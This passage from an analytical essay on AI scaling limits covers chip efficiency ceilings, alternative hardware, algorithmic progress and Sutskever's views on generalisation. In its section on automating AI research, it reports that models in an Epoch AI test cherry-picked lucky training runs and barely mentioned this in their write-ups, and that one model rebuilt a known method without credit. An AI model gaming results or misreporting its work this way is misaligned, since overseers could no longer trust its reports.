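or until about 2039. At the 27% a year in the table above, it would last 22 years. The true limit could easily be ten times higher or lower, since the authors aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Measured against Forethought's figure for today's chips, the same ceiling leaves room for 470-fold rather than 200-fold. The estimate also concerns what physics allows. Engineers may run out of affordable ways to approach the ceiling long before they reach it, and that is closer to what Dettmers claims.

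Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so even the full 200-fold gain would equal only a little over three years of growth. With the scaling exponent of 0.063 used earlier, that gain would cut the excess loss by 28%. Dettmers is wrong that chips have no room left to improve, but more efficient chips alone could not keep compute growing at the recent pace for long.

Developers were already nearly doubling their spending every year during the period of progress that Dettmers describes, although he writes that costs rose linearly then and have only now become exponential. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer rose 1.9-fold a year and its power 2-fold, while performance per watt rose only 1.34-fold. Scaling is therefore limited by how long developers can keep increasing their spending at this rate, which depends more on revenue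 and investors than on transistors.

### Dan Fu's reply

A week after the essay appeared, the cloud company Together AI published *Research POV* (2025), a summary of a reply by Dan Fu, who leads its work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Fu's main point is that developers use existing chips inefficiently. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and inference often achieves less than 10%. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the rest. Fu also notes that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so the results of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs were still to come.

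Other evidence supports Fu's point about utilisation. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI was getting about 11% of the peak speed of its roughly 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. That is well below the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs.

But better utilisation, like the features on Dettmers's list, is a gain that developers can make only once. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles the useful compute, and even reaching 100% would only multiply it by five. If compute grows fivefold a year, that equals one year of growth.

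The low figures for inference also partly support Dettmers, because they largely reflect the wait for memory, which faster arithmetic can't shorten. The two men agree about the mechanism to a large extent. Dettmers concludes that chips have nearly reached their limit, while Fu sees the idle circuits as capacity that nobody has used yet. They debated the question in January 2026 on a podcast, FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*

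### What has happened since the essay

The 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, mentioned in the previous section, comes from an index by Jason Li of Epoch AI that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li describes the method in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) and combines the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Because 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, the average chip in use could do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of rated arithmetic as a year earlier.

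Agents benefit most from better memory because they reuse so many stored results. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a test built from long coding sessions in which the system finds more than 95% of its earlier results in storage.

A test by the firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while answering each at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA's GB300 system served 61,400 agents per megawatt and its older H200 served 2,600, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is a 24-fold gain, although NVIDIA itself claims "up to 20x". Both systems ran the same large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GB300 system joins 72 GPUs with very fast links, so it can spread the model and its stored results across a whole rack. The gain would be smaller with a smaller model or a looser speed requirement,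 which would suit the H200 better. Still, no one could have predicted a gain like this from the chips' specifications, in which 16-bit efficiency less than doubled.

This is strong evidence that more efficient AI hardware doesn't require much more efficient arithmetic. It is weaker evidence against Dettmers, because he allowed for rack-level gains until 2026 or 2027 and NVIDIA was already selling the GB300 when he wrote. He claimed that the last generation with large improvements had arrived, so the fair test is the next one, Rubin. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that a Rubin GPU would read 22,000 GB a second from memory, compared with 8,000 for the B300. If it delivers that speed, memory, which he considers the main obstacle, will have become almost three times as fast in one generation.

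In his forecast about scaling, Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini models might mark the start of a plateau. One year later, quarterly sales of AI computing power and the top score on Epoch AI's capability index were both still rising at the rates given earlier. The "maybe one" year he gave scaling has passed without a plateau, and the "maybe two" years end in December 2027.

The falling price of AI is further evidence that progress depends on more than chips. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A 30% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar can explain only a small part of that fall, so most of it must come from better models and software.

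### Chips that compute in other ways

Dettmers discusses only digital chips. A reader in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) objected that he had ignored analog designs, which might be far more efficient. Four kinds of alternative have attracted serious research, but all are limited by how little of a chip's energy goes to arithmetic. In an H100, one 16-bit operation takes about 0.7 picojoules in total, of which the arithmetic uses perhaps 0.15. A technology that multiplied without using any energy but changed nothing else would save about a fifth of the total.

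**Analog computing in memory** avoids moving the parameters. The chip has a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing, and each resistor's conductance represents one parameter. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. The current through each resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up, so the chip multiplies a whole matrix by a list of inputs in one step.

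IBM researchers tested this on speech recognition. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) describes a chip with 35 million memory devices that sustained up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. The researchers ran a network of 45 million parameters on five of these chips with nearly the accuracy of ordinary software. The chip is about nine times as efficient as an H100 at 16 bits, but its efficiency is close to that of the best digital chips at 4 bits. The 4-bit comparison is fairer because analog values are also imprecise.

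Circuits at the edge of the grid convert digital numbers to voltages and the resulting currents back to digital numbers, which uses much of the energy. The resistors are also noisy, and their values drift over time. The speech network needed about three devices per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than 6,000 of these chips. Training is harder than running a model because it changes every parameter at every step and the devices are slow to rewrite.

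**Light-based chips** represent numbers by the strength of light beams. Tiny optical components weaken or combine the beams to multiply numbers, and detectors add up the results. Light doesn't have to charge a wire, so sending it further takes very little extra energy. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), researchers at the company Lightmatter report that their processor ran standard networks for image recognition, language and Atari games with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. That is impressive for a new technology, but still less than the 1.4 trillion per joule of an H100.

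Conversion is the main overhead here as well, because the data starts and ends as electrical signals. Light is also hard to store, and optical components are far larger than transistors because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light. Optics may be more useful for moving data than for computing. NVIDIA has introduced network switches with optical connections built into the chip package, which are meant to reduce the energy used to move data. Ordinary transistors still do the arithmetic.

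**Brain-inspired chips** keep memory next to the arithmetic, as the brain does, and some also do work only when a signal arrives, as a neuron does. IBM's NorthPole has only the first feature and is fully digital. IBM reported in 2024 that 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters at 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as the GPUs in the comparison did at their fastest response time. That comparison favours NorthPole, because GPUs are efficient only when they serve many users at once and each user waits a little longer.

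Intel's Loihi 2 has both features. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu et al., 2025) describes a language model with 370 million parameters adapted to the chip. In preliminary results, the model was up to three times as fast as a conventional model on a small GPU and used half the energy.

Memory on the chip is fast but takes up a lot of space. A NorthPole chip holds 224 megabytes, so the 35 GB model from the previous section would need over 150 chips, and a trillion-parameter model more than 2,000. Chips like Loihi also have a software problem, because they work best with networks designed for them, and few people develop such networks while the chips are rare. This is an example of the hardware lottery.

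**Chips that exploit thermal noise** produce random samples from the random motion that limits ordinary transistors. Some AI methods need huge numbers of these samples, for example to generate images. A digital chip needs many operations to produce each random number. A circuit operating near the noise level flips between 0 and 1 by itself, and designers can adjust how often it takes each value. When they connect many such circuits, the network settles into random patterns that follow a chosen probability distribution.

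In 2025 the start-up Extropic simulated a future chip of this kind and calculated that it could match a GPU at generating tiny black-and-white pictures of clothes, using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (2025), by the company Normal Computing, describes a physical device with eight connected circuits that could invert matrices of eight rows and columns. Its designers still have to show that larger devices work and can run useful models. Today's LLMs use nearly all their energy to multiply matrices and move data, and very little to generate random numbers, so this kind of chip would also need new models.

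The results from IBM and Lightmatter show that alternative chips can run real networks accurately. But these networks were hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and no one has trained a frontier model on such a chip. The chips' advantage over GPUs is also smallest in the tests closest to ordinary use. So far, AI has progressed without a new kind of chip.

### What the 20-watt brain proves

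The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of what one H100 uses, and people often cite this as proof that AI hardware could be vastly more efficient. The comparison depends on how much the brain computes, and Forethought puts the learning in a human lifetime at 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 30 years, a 20-watt brain uses 1.9 × 10¹⁰ joules, so it would perform about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is only about five times the efficiency of today's best chips at low precision, and far below the ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ that Ho and colleagues estimate for ordinary digital chips.

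The gap looks much larger for the energy used in learning. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at the efficiency and 40% utilisation of the H100 site described earlier, uses about 120 million kWh, or about 23,000 times as much as the brain. Only a factor of about 230 comes from energy per operation. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the number of operations, which depends on how the model learns rather than on the chip.

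All of this depends on the figure of 10²⁴, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude. Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, and nobody knows how much of their activity matters for thought. The figure for the brain's energy use also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's structure over hundreds of millions of years. A developer can train a model once and copy it to any number of chips, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

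AI may already use less energy than a person for a single piece of work. Even at 5% utilisation, the H100 site would use about 3,500 joules to produce the 700-token reply in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model. A person who spent ten minutes writing the same text would use 12,000 joules in the brain alone. But the person might write a better reply, and reasoning models often produce far more than 700 tokens before they answer, so either could be more efficient.

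The brain does prove that slow, imprecise parts can support general intelligence if memory and computation are in the same place. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and slow signals take less energy. Engineers could slow chips down too, but they would then need many more chips, which currently cost far more than electricity.

Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a larger brain, and that digital computers are approaching the same kind of limit. But the human limit comes from how much energy one body can get from food. A 1 GW data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, and its owners can build another.

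### What AI has added to chip design

AI could in principle speed up the search for better chips, but Dettmers thinks even a superintelligence would not make memory development or manufacturing much faster. The published results so far are useful but small. Google has used reinforcement learning since about 2020 to arrange the large blocks of circuits on its AI chips. It reported in 2021 that the method produced layouts as good as those of human experts in hours instead of months. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng et al., 2023) found that older methods generally did at least as well, but Google rejected the test as unfair.

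In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to programs, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and engineers included the simpler version in an upcoming chip. The same system made an important kernel for training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. Fu also points to models that write fast GPU kernels with human guidance. Faster kernels can improve performance within days on chips that companies already own, while a better circuit can only be used in the next generation of hardware.

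## Whether better algorithms can stand in for more computing

Developers who run short of chips or power can try to get more out of the computing they already have. Past progress makes this look promising. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that a language model needed 22,000 times less compute to reach a given level of performance in 2023 than in 2012. If researchers could repeat that gain without new hardware, a chip shortage would hardly matter.

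In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind this gain. Most of the researchers work at MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing. They could account for less than a hundredfold improvement in small models, and concluded that most of the rest came from methods whose savings grow as developers use more compute.

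### Removing one invention at a time

An ablation experiment removes one part of a system and measures how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on a small transformer, varying one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters) or the way the network represents word order. Each time, they measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same loss. If training takes twice as much compute without a component, that component has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

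Most of the changes gained less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but combining the changes in one network gave only 7.9. Presumably some of the changes solve the same problem, so a network that has one benefits less from another.

For three other improvements, which it didn't test, the team used rough estimates from earlier research: factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these three factors and 7.9 together gives about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

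### Gains that grow with compute

The researchers then compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token in its input. The team trained networks of both types, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each:

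| Network | Exponent α |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements since 2017 saved about the same share of compute at every size tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so it falls further behind as compute grows.

A simpler pair of curves shows how large this effect can become. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.08 and a new one has 0.10. C is the compute, in any convenient unit:

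old method: excess loss = C^(−0.08)

new method: excess loss = 0.946 × C^(−0.10)

| Compute used by the new method | Excess loss | Compute the old method needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.946 | 2 | 2× |
| 100 | 0.597 | 630 | 6.3× |
| 10,000 | 0.377 | 200,000 | 20× |

The new method is 2 times better than the old one at small scale and 20 times better at large scale, even though the method itself is unchanged. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by 21% with the new method and by 17% with the old one, and this difference compounds. The two methods tie at one-sixteenth of a unit of compute, and the new method is worse below that.

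In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352.

The other scale-dependent change was the correction that led to the Chinchilla model. An influential rule from 2020 favored larger networks over more text. For a hundredfold increase in compute, it recommended about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. Its 2022 replacement recommends increasing both about tenfold. The older rule did more harm as compute budgets grew, and correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

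All the other inventions together contributed a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. Ho and colleagues estimated a total of 22,000, which is 6.5 times larger. Better data could account for some of the difference.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls "heroically extrapolating". If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000. Few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. The conclusion that transformers gain on LSTMs as compute grows is much safer than the figure of 352.

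### An advance in ideas or an advance in computing?

The formula for effective compute multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency, treating the two as independent. But when a method is scale-dependent, adding compute also raises its measured efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. A researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even in years with no new algorithms.

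The transformer was a necessary breakthrough. By the MIT estimate, a developer in 2023 who had only LSTMs would have needed 352 times as much compute to match an early transformer. At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, compute takes 3.6 years to grow that much, and by then developers with transformers would have been further ahead. More computing can therefore make up for a missing idea for a while, but the amount required keeps rising. Growth in computing after 2017 also made the transformer far more valuable than it had been that year.

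If most gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a shortage of chips slows progress directly and also reduces the benefit of methods researchers already have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, a mathematical model in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them. Without that compute, even a large improvement in algorithms achieves nothing until developers have more chips. Real methods are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but the model shows why it matters whether the next invention depends on scale.

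A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, divides inventions into two groups. Compute-independent inventions help at every scale. Compute-dependent ones do little in small models, or even make them worse, and pay off only with a lot of compute. On a language model with 165 million parameters, the team combined three compute-independent techniques:

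- layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range
- rotary embeddings, a way of representing word order
- FlashAttention, a program that moves less data while it calculates.

Together these gave a gain of 3.5. Josephson credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale and estimates that compute-dependent inventions produced perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

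That estimate is less solid than the MIT result. The team sorted inventions partly by whether they appeared only in large models, and it ran its own tests at a single model size. One of its main examples, multi-query attention, reduces the memory needed to store earlier parts of a text. That is useful in a big model, but it is a different benefit from reducing training compute.

### DeepSeek-V3

Because US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, its V3 model is a good test of how far better methods can replace hardware. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and their performance was broadly similar. The GPU-hours below come from Josephson, and the other figures come from the developers or are calculated from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

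| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours for the final run | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |

DeepSeek used one-eleventh of the GPU-hours. It used H800 chips, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links. Josephson attributes the saving to three techniques.

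**Mixture of experts** replaces the large fully connected layers of a transformer with many smaller networks, called experts. A small routing network picks a few experts to process each token. The model can therefore store a lot of information in its parameters while using only about 5% of them for each token.

**Multi-head latent attention** compresses the results that the model stores for earlier tokens, so that long texts take up less memory.

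Mixed-precision training uses 8-bit numbers for most multiplications and longer numbers for the steps where rounding errors would do the most harm.

Going by the table, mixture of experts seems to account for most of the difference in GPU-hours. Meta's run needed about 11.5 times as many operations as DeepSeek's, which is almost exactly the ratio of their GPU-hours. Each GPU performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in both runs. The 8-bit numbers should have made DeepSeek's chips faster, but the slower links and the traffic between experts probably cancelled that advantage.

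Josephson says that DeepSeek's most important techniques were compute-dependent. This is plausible for mixture of experts, since each expert learns from only a fraction of the training text, so the total amount of text must be large. Compressed attention also matters most in large models with long inputs. But the XLab team found mixture of experts too demanding to test, and Gundlach and colleagues relied on earlier research to assume it gives a twofold gain at every scale. Neither group measured how its benefit changes with compute.

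DeepSeek-V3 shows that a better method can replace about nine-tenths of the computing in a particular training run. But the run still took as much computing as 2,000 GPUs can do in 58 days, so it doesn't show that a laboratory with little hardware could have done the same. The comparison with Meta's model also somewhat overstates the benefit of DeepSeek's design, because Meta had chosen an unusually simple design and DeepSeek had longer to improve its data.

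Savings of this kind haven't reduced the demand for chips. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says leading companies regularly find ways to improve efficiency by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He says companies respond by spending more, and the savings "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models".

### What it costs to find a better method

Researchers usually can't tell from theory whether an idea will work, so they have to train models to find out. At the three developers in Ostrovsky's figures, experiments and other development work took more than three times as much compute as the final training run.

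Finding better algorithms takes more computing when their benefits depend on scale, because small tests can mislead. In the example with two curves, a team that tested the new method with a twentieth of a unit of compute would have found it slightly worse and might have dropped it. The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale" but fail in large models.

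The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this is a serious obstacle. He argues that researchers can test an idea at several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones, and that progress hasn't slowed even though very few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most academic researchers can get. Both can be right. Developers don't need a full-sized run to test every idea, but the experiments needed for reliable results keep getting bigger.

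How much does a shortage of compute for experiments slow research? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45**

If AI assistants quadrupled the amount of research labour and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). If compute quadrupled as well, progress would be four times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula reflects the idea that extra researchers are of limited use without more chips to test their ideas.

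METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively credited help from AI with about 80% of it. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more compute for experiments to keep its faster researchers supplied, and that this brings AI's share below 50%.

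The evidence is too uncertain to settle the exact share. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company linked the rise both to its AI coding tool and to more available compute, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

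### Progress with compute held fixed

There is also good evidence that methods can improve quickly without more compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. AlexNet was tiny by today's standards, so this gain didn't depend on large budgets. Hernandez and Brown also cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed between half as much and as much as better hardware in fields such as computer chess and physics simulation.

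The most direct test for language models is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). Patel and Han took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained the designs on the collections in different combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. With that budget, the newest data was worth a factor of 12 over the oldest, and the newest design a factor of 3.7. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering web pages. Some now train a small model to predict which pages will help.

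Together, the newest design and data needed about one-fifteenth as much compute as the oldest, an improvement of 57% a year. At that rate, better methods take three and a half years to match one year of fivefold growth in compute. Patel and Han also warn that filtering may help large models less, because they need so much text that developers can't discard much of it. They think new designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, for example by keeping the calculations stable.

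Progress looks faster in a comparison at larger scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took the same amount of compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this equals an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. This is a problem for the MIT account because the largest item on its list, the switch to transformers, can't explain a difference between two transformers.

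Some of the gain may come from compute that nobody counted. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. If gpt-oss-20b learned from bigger models, producing it took more compute than its own training run used. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it is much less useful for creating a model better than any before it.

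Small experiments can also produce ideas that work in large models. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Muon, an optimizer that came out of this contest in 2024, cut the record time by 21%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

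Better algorithms can replace a good deal of computing, especially for matching the performance of an existing model. There is much less evidence that they can keep improving the best models with a fixed amount of computing, because leading developers have never stopped adding more.

### Can AI invent the missing method?

If AI could invent better methods, the number of researchers would no longer limit the search for them. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this by asking two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for the stage of training that follows pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model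 had seen the paper that introduced it.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, or 35% on a more generous reading. However, its technique slowed training and seems to have been copied from older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described these repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final write-up.

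Newer models then tried the task with an unfair advantage, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

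This was only one task, and a demanding one. SDPO is a success that Epoch AI picked from the published literature, and many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the same conclusion, identifying a lack of creativity and judgment as the main weakness of current systems.

AI has done better when the target is precise and a program can check every attempt. The article on the nanoGPT contest lists four recent improvements that people made with AI's help. It also describes TTT-Discover, a system that made one GPU program over 15% faster than the best human version. AI can speed up research at Anthropic without inventing new methods by itself, perhaps because it writes code and runs experiments for people who choose what to try.

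Better AI researchers would still need chips. Epoch AI's test used 3,000 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used for its final training run. That was enough to test a technique like SDPO, but searching for methods that help only at large scale would take far more.

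## Ilya Sutskever's argument that models generalise worse than people

Better algorithms reduce the computing AI needs, but Ilya Sutskever thinks AI lacks something more basic, a way of learning that carries over to new situations as well as human learning does. Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper and was later chief scientist of OpenAI. In 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which plans to build only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out".

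### The argument

Sutskever found it puzzling that models do very well on hard tests, yet affect the economy much less than their scores would suggest and make strange mistakes. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, it brings back the first one. He wasn't sure of the cause, but suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, or that developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests.

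Sutskever said the great advantage of pretraining was that nobody had to decide what to teach a model. More text and more computing made it better at almost everything, which gave companies a low-risk way to spend money. But the supply of text is finite. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks a new age of research has begun, "just with big computers". He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

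The scaling law is consistent with this. With the exponent of 0.063 used earlier, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by about 25%. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes just under three years, so Sutskever's prediction can't be fully tested before autumn 2028.

Text is getting scarce at about the same pace. Under the rule that led to Chinchilla, a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3, a 2025 model, on 36 trillion, so the next hundredfold increase in compute would need 156 to 360 trillion. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The next increase would therefore take at least half of the central estimate, and the one after that would take at least five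 times the whole estimate. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times or by having models write more. They can also use the compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

Sutskever considers poor generalisation the root of the problem. He said models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel divided this into two questions. The first, about sample efficiency, is why a model needs so much more data than a person. The second is why models are so hard to teach. A senior researcher can teach a junior colleague by showing them some code and explaining how to think about a problem. To teach a model the same thing, developers have to build a series of scored tasks.

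Sutskever said he had many opinions on the missing principle that would let models generalise as well as people, but couldn't discuss them because AI companies no longer share such ideas freely. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He later clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. His claim is therefore compatible with the rising test scores of 2026. It is also hard to refute, because he has not named a measurement that would prove him wrong.

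### How practice for a test can raise only the score

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

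An invented example shows how this could make test scores a poor measure of ability. Suppose that a programmer's work includes 1,000 kinds of task, that a test covers 50 of them, and that a model succeeds 40% of the time on every kind. The developer builds training tasks for the 50 kinds in the test, and the model's success rate on those rises to 90%. If nothing carries over to the other 950 kinds, its average across all the work rises to only 42.5%. If half of the improvement carries over, the average reaches 66%. The test score is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't show how well the model generalises.

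This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers want good results at launch and so ask which training would help with the tests. However, Sutskever was relying on what he had heard about other companies, and public evidence is thin. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new questions in the style of a well-known test of school arithmetic. Several models did noticeably worse on the new questions, but the leading ones scored about the same on both sets. The leading models had therefore not just memorised the old questions, but they might still have had too much practice at that type of question, which the experiment could not detect.

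### Why a final score teaches so little

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the model works through a problem in thousands of steps and the training program grades only the final answer. The program then uses that one grade to adjust every step. If the grade is simply right or wrong, and p is the model's chance of being right, the average information in one grade is

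**information (bits) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of success, p, is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because failure was almost certain anyway. In pretraining, a text of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 separate corrections.

A single grade also doesn't show which steps were good. A value function addresses this by estimating, partway through an attempt, how likely it is to succeed. The training program can then credit each step with the change in the estimate. Sutskever gave the example of chess, where a player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game.

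Suppose a model solves a certain maths problem half of the time. In one attempt it spends 1,000 steps on method A, gives up, switches to method B and succeeds. If only the final answer is graded, every step gets the same credit, which is the grade for this attempt (100) minus the model's average grade (50).

| Part of the attempt | Estimated chance of success | Credit with a value function | Credit from the final grade |
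|---|---|---|---|
| Working on method A | falls from 50% to 30% | −20 | +50 |
| Switching to method B | rises from 30% to 60% | +30 | +50 |
| Finishing method B | rises from 60% to 100% | +40 | +50 |

The final grade rewards the model for the 1,000 wasted steps as much as for the solution. This error averages out over many attempts, because those that begin with method A fail more often, but running that many attempts takes a lot of computing.

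Citing the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, Patel pointed out that long chains of reasoning can follow so many paths that it may be hard to train a value function that scores half-finished ones well. Programmers often have a wrong idea, then go back and change something, so an attempt that looks bad halfway through may still succeed. Sutskever replied that this might be difficult but was "nothing deep learning can't do".

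Sutskever suspects that emotions play this role in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. One case recalled from memory is weak evidence, and the damage may have affected more than the man's emotions.

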